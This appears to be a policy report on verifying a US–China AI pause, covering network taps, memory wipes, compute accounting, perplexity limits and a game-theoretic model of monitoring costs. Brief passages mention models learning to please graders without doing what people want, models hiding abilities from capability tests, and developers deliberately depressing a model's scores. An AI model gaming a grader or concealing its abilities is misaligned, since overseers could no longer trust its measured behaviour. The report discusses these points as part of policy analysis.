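A company could answer every customer honestly and use the chips' spare capacity for something else. The tap would not detect this other work unless its results left the data center, so the inspecting side also needs to know how much of the chips' capacity the declared work uses. It can estimate this from the sampled records by measuring how much computation or memory each answer requires and comparing the total with what the chips could provide.

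Memory checks test what a machine is holding in memory at a given moment. The inspecting side asks for a random piece of the declared model and times the response. Reading from main memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast drive takes several microseconds, so a slow response suggests the data were stored elsewhere. If the declared model and its working data fill nearly all the memory, there is little room for another model. But AI servers share data over very fast connections, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing device on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbor's.

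A memory wipe removes anything a company has not declared. The inspecting side fills the machine with random data, checks random pieces of it to confirm the machine holds all of it, and then lets the company reload the permitted model. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the fast memory of a few hundred chips, and hours if their servers also contain drives. Amodo's first test reportedly took about a day for one rack and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped. Keeping drives out of the monitored racks would avoid most of that delay.

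Bandwidth limits are meant to block training while allowing inference, which usually moves far less data between machines. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer estimates that a rack of about 100 chips serving text receives about 20 kilobytes per second, and suggests a limit of 100 kilobytes per second. The fast cables that now connect racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second, 4 million times as much as the limit. A terabyte of weights crosses such a cable in under three seconds, but would take almost four months under the limit. A service that handles video would need a much higher limit. Bandwidth limits alone would not reliably stop training, because developers could adapt their methods.

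### How strict the checks have to be

Clymer spent about a week working out how strict these measures would have to be to slow training substantially. The table gives the thresholds and Clymer's original view of whether engineers could put each measure in place securely with a year's preparation.

| Measure | Threshold | Feasible with a year's preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for work or memory | Declared work explains more than 95 percent of computation | Probably, though nobody had demonstrated a robust version |
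| Memory wipes | Every few minutes, covering more than 99.99 percent of memory | Perhaps not |
| Recomputation | Less than 0.01 percent of output could carry hidden data | Probably, but it was unclear whether the share could go below 1 percent |

Clymer expects that meeting any one of these thresholds would probably make training impractical with current methods. The 95 percent figure allows for chips that a state might have hidden elsewhere. If the state could hide 5 percent of its chips in secret data centers, the small remainder at declared sites would add little.

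Prototypes were far from meeting these thresholds when Clymer wrote. Existing recomputation methods left about 1 percent of output unexplained, 100 times the limit. Exact recomputation might close that gap, but the inspecting side would also need to run more than 300 checks a day. To be 95 percent confident that less than 0.01 percent of records are false, it has to check about 30,000 without finding a failure. Wipes are further from meeting their threshold, since they currently take much longer than the few minutes Clymer would allow between them.

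Clymer originally concluded that it was unclear whether governments could introduce effective checks on short notice. In a later note at the top of the post, written after more thought and conversations, Clymer considers it feasible to develop the measures quickly, expects prototypes of some within a few months, and thinks recomputation and memory accounting are probably workable. The note offers no test results, so it is evidence of little more than an informed change of mind.

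Clymer thinks developers would need at least a year to find ways around the strict measures, unless AI was doing much of the research. The measures would therefore outlast a three-month deal. But the deal's purpose is to prevent recursive self-improvement, and if that has already begun, Clymer sees no fundamental reason why the measures would keep working. Governments would therefore have to install them before AI systems could rapidly redesign training.

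### What engineers have tested

Amodo, a hardware engineering company, is building a pilot of the recomputation system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method of judging whether an answer came from the declared model even if rerunning the model doesn't reproduce the answer exactly. Amodo is also working on hashing network traffic, analyzing power use and wiping memory. A single rack can test whether the parts work together, but not whether a government could install thousands of taps without missing a cable.

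Lucid Computing, a startup, is focusing on whether such systems survive an attack. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute. The project begins with two servers, each with eight H100s, that continue their normal work during the tests. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, how the institute is using them, and which model they have loaded.

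A separate device checks each server's built-in software before it starts and signs readings of the server's power use. The processors report which model is running, and a network card limits traffic. Another machine compares all this with a list of declared jobs. The institute's security team then tries to defeat the system, for example by faking power readings or tampering with the hardware. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the two organizations agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

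This first version doesn't test recomputation, which Lucid plans to add later. It also relies partly on security features inside the chips, which Cankaya's design avoids. One of its targets is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. That would help spot a large discrepancy, but it is twice the 5 percent that Clymer's threshold would leave unexplained. Lucid says that the result will not be a "treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from 16 chips to 100,000.

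According to Lucid, a progress review by Amodo found that the basic recomputation methods had advanced significantly, but almost everything else needed for a working system had not. It rated the security of the recomputation computers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Independent experts had not started attacking recomputation systems to test them. A government in a crisis would want the results of such attacks before it relied on the equipment.

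### Lead times

The two most detailed studies of AI verification, both from 2025, list the options in the same order of readiness. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. They don't say how many years each layer would take to be ready, so the table shows their order beside the rough times given earlier from Harack and colleagues.

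| Kind of monitoring | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Use in a three-month deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Some assurance with little preparation | Comparatively quick | From the first week |
| Taps and sensors outside the chip | A cheater could probably get around them until research advances | As little as several months of focused work | A few large sites, if tested prototypes exist |
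| Security features inside the chip | The same, and companies might have to replace insecure chips | Years | None that a rival could rely on |

The estimates for taps are compatible, because building a working device can take only months, while making it withstand a hostile government can take much longer. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) expect that a small team could build a demonstration tap in a few months. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record their traffic.

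The location of the taps affects their cost and how soon they could be ready. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the cables connecting a data center to the outside world would add less than 0.01 percent to its cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Taps on the optical cables inside would add 0.2 to 1.5 percent, or up to $150 million, and could probably record only random samples of the traffic. Taps on the copper cables within racks would take at least a year to develop before manufacturing could begin. An interim deal would therefore have to rely on taps at the edge of each site.

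Chips with built-in security features are already on sale, but these features suit domestic regulation better than an agreement between rivals. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that within two to three years, a regulator could require chip-based proof of which model produced an answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the current features do not yet cover work spread over many chips, which includes all large training runs. China would also have to trust the American company that designed the chips.

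### Recording first, checking later

Cankaya's design separates collecting evidence from judging it, which would help an interim deal. Before the sealed facilities were ready, the two governments could install taps at the edge of their largest sites and begin recording hashes, while companies stored the traffic. Clymer says Google processes 480 trillion words and word fragments a month. Storing 200 bytes for each would take about 96 petabytes, which fits on roughly 3,200 large hard drives. Other traffic could multiply that figure, but storage would still cost little compared with the chips.

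Knowing that inspectors could check its records in the third month, perhaps with better software, might deter a company from cheating in the first. But the later check would not give the other side any warning, because a large cluster could complete a dangerous run within the first month. Until recomputation starts, warning has to come from people and simple equipment. Inspectors can unplug the fast cables between racks at sites that only do inference, bandwidth limiters can raise an alarm if traffic jumps, and power meters can show that a supposedly idle building is busy.

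The taps also need guards from the first day. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of the building, everyone who enters it and the cables, because a single unmonitored cable could carry the results of a forbidden run out of the building. Each government would have to let the other's personnel stay at its most important data centers around the clock, which is a much larger concession than letting them install a device.

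## Compute accounts and limits on prediction error

Devices that check a company's records are useful only if the two governments have agreed what the records should measure. Most proposals so far would limit or report the number of operations in a training run. Two proposals from November 2026 use other measures. Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen want AI companies to report what share of their compute goes into making AI more capable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on limits on how well their models predict text. Both proposals are meant for companies and would be harder for states to use.

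### How a company would account for its compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in chip-hours, with the time, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs it also logs the code, the data and any AI agents involved. For inference it logs the model, and whether the output later feeds into training.
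2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI and human reviewers then separate work that improves capabilities from everything else, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

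In one example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities, apparently 64 percent on research and development and 2 percent on serving customers whose conversations it later trains on. Serving other customers takes 19 percent. If the company slows down, the capabilities share falls to 20 percent and the share for other customers rises to 51 percent. The company could keep its chips busy and perhaps earn more from them, so it would resist a slowdown less than a halt.

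The cut leaves the company with 30 percent of its former compute for capabilities only while its total compute stays the same. If the total doubled every year, the 20 percent share would equal the former capabilities compute after about 21 months. Negotiators could ignore this growth in a three-month deal, but in a longer one they would have to lower the share or limit new chips.

A limit on the share also doesn't forbid any particular run. For a state with 2 million chips, 20 percent is 400,000, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about a week. The advantage of limiting the share rather than single runs is that the accounts include the thousands of small experiments and AI agents that would drive recursive self-improvement.

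### Which work improves capabilities

Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes algorithm experiments, data preparation, training, and the inference that supports all three. They admit they can't define the category precisely, but they want to prevent a company from using the exempt compute to make its models much more capable.

A company might train a model to find deliberate sabotage in code written by AI agents. This is safety research, but the same model could grade code during reinforcement learning and so help train a better coding model. Under Dean and Larsen's rule it counts as capabilities work, though a company close to its limit would have a strong incentive to call it safety research.

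Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the easiest rule to apply would count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity. They exempt some work so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what AI can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They suggest dropping the exemptions for narrow safety research and product development if these prove too hard to judge.

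Two rival governments should probably start without those exemptions. American and Chinese officials would then have fewer experiments to argue about, since most of the exempt compute would be serving customers. But safety research would have to compete with capabilities research for the same 20 percent.

### What an error of 6 percent could hide

Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic procedure strong enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit would give companies a reason to exploit the procedure's loopholes. They argue that additional auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even under significant pressure. Two of their main worries are compute left out of a company's accounts and capabilities work labeled as something else. Either can distort a report without any executive lying outright. They reached the 6 percent figure by reasoning about possible attacks, so a trial audit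 could change it.

If the figure refers to total compute, a company that reports using 20 percent might be using 26 percent. That is still far below 66 percent, so the audit would have confirmed a large slowdown. But 6 percent of a state's 2 million chips is 120,000 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 24 days. An agreement to prevent one dangerous run therefore needs a smaller margin of error than an agreement to slow down.

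The 30 published project descriptions would help catch mislabeled work. Because the company draws the sample in proportion to compute, large projects are more likely to appear in it. If 5 percent of the compute in exempt projects were mislabeled, a report would have a 79 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project, and two reports would have a 95 percent chance. But the company writes the descriptions, so auditors would have to compare them with the code.

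### Would it work between states?

Dean and Larsen rely on the law to discourage false reports. They would start by putting the reports under California's AI safety law, SB 53, and then move them into financial disclosures or regulations with serious penalties. A chief executive who might face prosecution would check the figures carefully. The threat of prosecution doesn't work if the government that prosecutes false reports has also ordered them. States would need to check the logs independently, using methods such as network taps and recomputation, and include hidden and military data centers in the accounts.

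Secrecy is another obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR see sensitive evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A Chinese inspector would be both an auditor and a representative of those other developers. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic also remained very uncertain about what much of the evidence meant, even with full access to it.

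Customer privacy creates a further gap. Some customers' contracts require the AI company to keep no record of their conversations, so Dean and Larsen's logs would omit those transcripts. A government could use a front company with such a contract to run AI research agents, and the logs would show only an ordinary account using a lot of inference. An agreement could close this gap by counting all unrecorded use above a certain amount as capabilities work.

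Equal percentages would also preserve any gap in compute between the two countries. A country with four times as much compute as the other would keep four times as much for research. Beijing might therefore ask for a limit set as a number of chips, while Washington would prefer one set as a percentage.

A first exchange of accounts could still happen quickly, because some of the measuring has begun. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. It also measures how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents. The outside evaluators that Anthropic has promised to admit would monitor these figures. Two governments could begin by exchanging unaudited accounts of this kind, and each could check the other's figures against what it knows about the other's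 chips.

### Perplexity in a small example

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these, which is the cube root of their product, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so here it is 4. This is about as much uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely options. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

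Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they also call loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n correct tokens. The two models in the example score 1.39 and 0.69.

OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the average probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model with the mathematics results. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at log-perplexities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the average probability would be about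 50 percent.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross an agreed limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. Deciding where to set the limit is difficult. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of prediction error.

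Perplexity still has advantages for monitoring. It reflects improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations misses. It is also predictable, because loss falls along a regular curve as developers increase model size, data and compute (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). A developer could therefore forecast whether a run would cross the limit, and inspectors could follow the loss during the run. A single number also reveals little about how a company achieved it, though Pachocki acknowledges that it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

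### A sudden acceleration, or catching up

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A developer at 0.76 would take nearly three years to reach 0.70 at the earlier rate, but less than five months at the recent rate. Negotiators who set a limit at 0.70 would need to know which rate will continue.

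The acceleration may be a one-time jump. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. gw doesn't claim to be certain, but treats this as the default explanation. It would also fit the fact that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase considers that unlikely, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

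Broader measures of capability did not speed up in the same way. On December 5, METR proposed that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which could explain the discrepancy. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual research, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Two governments should be cautious about basing a limit on less than a year of fast progress at one company.

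### Kaplan's reply

In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why loss by itself would be a poor basis for a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, developers can game it, and limiting it would push them toward reinforcement learning.

The evidence for the first objection is strong. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index, and the models took the tests under varying conditions, so small differences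 mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

Without auditors, a company could easily game a limit on perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. More subtly, a company could raise a model's log-perplexity from 0.76 to 0.89, close to GPT-4's, by making it give one correct token in every 100 a probability of one in a million. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly train the model further to bring out abilities that the company had suppressed.

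Even honest scores can be hard to compare. Suppose one model splits a text into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another splits it into 200 tokens with an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the text equally well, but a rule against average losses below 0.90 would forbid only the first. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily prepare a shared test text. In an agreement between states, that party would have to keep the text secret until the test, because a company that knew it could train its model to do badly on it.

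Kaplan's third objection matters most for an agreement against recursive self-improvement. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter successors despite the limit. Reinforcement learning also has safety problems, since models can learn to score well with the grader without doing what people want.

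Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit as part of a larger system, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki did not name a third party. The Larsen group prefers compute reallocation, which Larsen helped design. Both methods would leave a reserve that could speed up a breakout. Under a perplexity limit, researchers could keep discovering better training methods and use them all once the limit ended. Under reallocation, a company could quickly move chips back to research. But if it took those chips from customers, the customers would notice slower service or higher prices, which would give the other side some warning.

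### Smaller runs at the frontier

Kaplan's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations, often considerably less, also weakened the case for agreements that cover only very large runs. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for regulating large developers, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

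A threshold of 10²⁵ would be much harder for a rival state to monitor than one of 10²⁶. On the earlier assumptions, about 3,200 chips could complete a 10²⁵ run in three months, compared with 32,000 for a 10²⁶ run. The smaller cluster would draw about 4 megawatts, which is less than satellites can reliably detect. The world's known frontier chips could fill roughly 6,300 clusters of that size. Domestic regulators can ask every company for its records, but a rival state would have to find the clusters that owners were hiding.

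The most capable models may still need larger runs. Replying to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 used 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. On those guesses, a cheater would need about 10²⁶ operations to match Fable 5.0, and more to match a later version. Nesov also guessed that a bigger run, which Anthropic has delayed until January 2027, would use about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If these guesses are right, an attempt to move well beyond today's best models would, for now, exceed a threshold of 10²⁶.

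### Combining the measures

Kaplan would rather test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems AI performs. These measures are more directly related to the danger, but individual tests become less useful as models improve. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a widely used test, in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so there was almost no room left for improvement. METR has the same problem with newer tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

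Putting models on a single scale makes the pace of progress easier to follow. On Epoch AI's scale, the leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch also compares this trend with data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. But a yearly trend would be hard to judge within three months, so an interim deal would do better to rely on compute accounts at declared sites and treat any single run over a set limit as a warning. Perplexity and capability tests could then show whether a new model was better than the other side expected from the accounts.

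| Measure | What it reveals | How soon | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | The size of one run | A rough maximum at once, from the number of chips; the actual total needs records | Better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous, and small experiments don't count |
| Share of compute | How much effort goes into more capable AI, including experiments and agents | Unaudited figures within weeks; audited ones later | Companies mislabel research or use chips outside the accounts, and total compute grows |
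| Perplexity | How well a pretrained model predicts text, including gains from better algorithms | During pretraining, once both sides accept a test | It misses reinforcement learning, and a developer can make a model score badly |
| Capability tests | What a finished model can do | After training, once testers have access to the model | Tests become too easy, models may hide abilities, and a state may withhold its best model |

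## A model of how long an agreement can hold

Two governments that agree on what to measure must still decide how long they can rely on the measurements. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a mutual pause in AI development and finds that it needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. In the main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. That figure depends on invented inputs, but the need for monitoring would grow in any pause during which companies keep installing chips.

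### Two countries and four outcomes

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Under the agreement, both stop research that makes AI more capable but continue safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays for the monitoring and then decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pause capabilities research or secretly continue it. If only one country cheats and monitoring detects it in time, the other can restart its own program or keep waiting.

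The table shows what each outcome is worth before the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| **Leader advances** | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The numbers come from a simple formula:

value = chance of avoiding catastrophe × (value of survival + value of control gained) − costs

Gan values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. Each country gets half the control if both pause or both race, while a country that breaks out successfully gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the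 country that breaks out.

Without monitoring, this is the prisoner's dilemma again, so both countries race and end up with 1.0. Even with monitoring, a race is still possible. The model can show that an agreement would hold, but not that two governments would reach it.

### Why a halted leader stays ahead

A follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by reading its papers or training on its models' outputs. Its speed is:

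speed = a + d × G

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the gap in capability, and d is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader.

Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and the follower advances by 10 units a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from the leader. The raw lead is six months. If the leader halts, the follower has less left to learn each month. After six months it is still 19 units behind and its speed has fallen to 4.5 units a month. By the time it catches up, it is moving at only 2. The total time is:

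catch-up time = ln(1 + d × G ÷ a) ÷ d

where ln is the natural logarithm. With these numbers, d is 8 ÷ 60, or about 13 percent a month, and catching up takes 12 months, twice the raw lead.

Gan's full version also lets research speed up as models improve and compute grows. It uses the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, which together imply that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. The 12 months are in the middle of the interim deal proposal's estimate of 10 to 14 months for China, though both figures rely on a guess that the gap is six months.

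### The price of deterrence

Gan describes the intensity of monitoring by m, the average number of findings a month while a country is cheating. If a breakout takes w months to succeed, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−m × w), where e is about 2.718. Let C be the value of cooperation, B the value of a successful breakout and R the value of a race. Cheating doesn't pay if:

m ≥ ln[(B − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w

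Monitoring also costs each country k for every unit of m. A country will join only if cooperation is still worth at least as much as a race after it has paid:

m ≤ (C − R) ÷ k

An agreement can hold when some level of monitoring would deter both countries from a breakout without costing either country more than it gains from cooperating.

In the example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and k is 27, so neither will accept more than 0.056 findings a month, or one every 18 months. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. Deterring it takes 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 findings a month, which reduces each country's gain by 0.86.

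That much monitoring gives only a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, the same figure as the simple formula in the first section gives for these payoffs. If a government cheated anyway, through misjudgment or because it valued winning more than its rival had assumed, it would have a 68 percent chance of success. Limiting that chance to 10 percent would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for. This agreement would be far too weak for a president who needed to be confident of stopping a breakout.

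### Why the limit is month 18.9

During the pause the gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the follower could do its own research twice as fast after a year. In the simplified example, raising the follower's own research from 2 to 4 units a month cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to about 8. Gan's full calculation gives these figures:

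| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 1.80 |

Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than a race, both countries would still accept monitoring in month 18 but not in month 24. The cost reaches 1.5 in month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.9 months.

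The date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8. The 36-month pause would then be so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't hold even at the start.

A slow response also shortens the time an agreement can hold. The limit falls from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after a finding, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

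### What Gan measured and what Gan assumed

None of the inputs is a direct measurement of the United States or China.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag and catch-up time | 6 and 12 months | Judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Share of the follower's progress that comes from the leader | 81 percent at first | Calculated from the lag, the catch-up time and other assumptions |
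| Time a leader's breakout needs | 12 months | Gan's assumption |
| Values of the outcomes and cost of monitoring | As above | Chosen for illustration |

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

Outside estimates of compute suggest a much earlier limit. Gan's follower does its own research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of US export controls, projects that in 2027 the United States will have about 7 times as much compute as Chinese firms can use if Washington takes a transactional approach, and 12 times as much if it enforces strict controls. China would then have roughly 14 or 8 percent of the American total. Interpolating between Gan's results for followers with more compute puts the limit at about month 4 for 14 percent and month 7 for 8 percent. The comparison is rough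 because national totals include chips that do no AI research, but it suggests that 18.9 months is optimistic for these two countries and that a three-month deal would still fit within the limit.

The agreement is weaker still when the follower has as much compute as the leader. A follower six months behind would then catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could hold at Gan's price for monitoring.

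The model also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. In Gan's calculation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause passes the leader, but the leader still reaches AI better than top human experts first, in month 39.6. The breakout therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance for cyberattacks.

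A leader that breaks out has no gap to close, and Gan assumes it needs 12 months for a decisive advance. People who fear recursive self-improvement expect a much faster advance. If a breakout needed only one month, about the length of the 10²⁶-operation run discussed earlier, deterring it would take 0.383 findings a month, about seven times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. The countries would pay for that much only if monitoring were much cheaper than Gan assumes or if each valued the agreement much more.

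If strategic control is worth 50 instead of 4, a breakout is more tempting, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 32 to 67 percent. But each country also gains more from avoiding a catastrophic race and will pay for much more monitoring, so the agreement can survive until the catch-up time falls to 3.5 months. This is reassuring only if money is what limits monitoring. Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but not the secrets it reveals, which may matter more to two great powers.

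### When restarting is too dangerous

The only punishment in the model is that the other country restarts its program. That threat works if restarting is better for that country than waiting while the cheater wins. In the example, the threat works because a race is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6.

But the example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in a race. In Gan's underlying scenario, taken from the AI Futures Project, the chance is 80 percent if both countries race from the start of the pause. The leader would then rather let the follower win than join the race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

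A government that believes a race would probably be fatal has good reason to want a pause, but its threat to restart if a rival cheats may not be believable. This is an argument for other punishments, such as trade restrictions.

### Who would be stuck in second place?

Trade pressure might also persuade a reluctant country to join. Salib and Simon Goldstein favor threatening to restrict trade because they expect China to reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

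Chinese sources support this view of Beijing's fears. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, published a commentary during the May summit that called American policy technological containment and discussed its unintended consequences. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with state television, that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) is more hopeful and credits the summit with making discussion of AI more pragmatic. None of these sources states an official negotiating position.

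Cold War precedents that Americans like to cite may also be less persuasive in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart there that Washington and Moscow had spent more than a decade building toward nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

Americans have the opposite fear, that China would use the pause to catch up. It could buy or make more chips without breaking a rule against training runs, then restart from a stronger position. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume it later in a worse position, and prefers adjusting the speed of development to stopping it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, answer part of this worry by arguing that if American companies slow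 down, Chinese companies have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

Both fears are reasonable, and the same policy can ease one while making the other worse. Strict chip controls would keep China's compute low, which in Gan's model gives the United States more time to respond to cheating. But they would also confirm the suspicion that the pause is a form of containment. Rhodium Group describes how supporters of maximal controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows in parallel.

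Gan assumes that each country ends up with the same share of control after a pause as after a race. Suppose instead that Chinese leaders expect 50 percent of the control after a race but only 40 percent after a pause. Cooperation is then worth 2.14 to them instead of 2.5. Under Gan's formulas, the agreement would hold only if the follower needed at least 15.6 months to catch up. The follower needs only 12 months even at the start, so no deal could hold.

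### Would a trade threat work?

With a trade threat added, the agreement in this example could hold for almost two years. This assumes that China would lose 1 unit from throttled trade if it refused to join or if monitors caught it cheating. It also assumes that the United States would lose nothing from the throttling, that China couldn't retaliate, and that the United States would get the other 60 percent of control under the pause.

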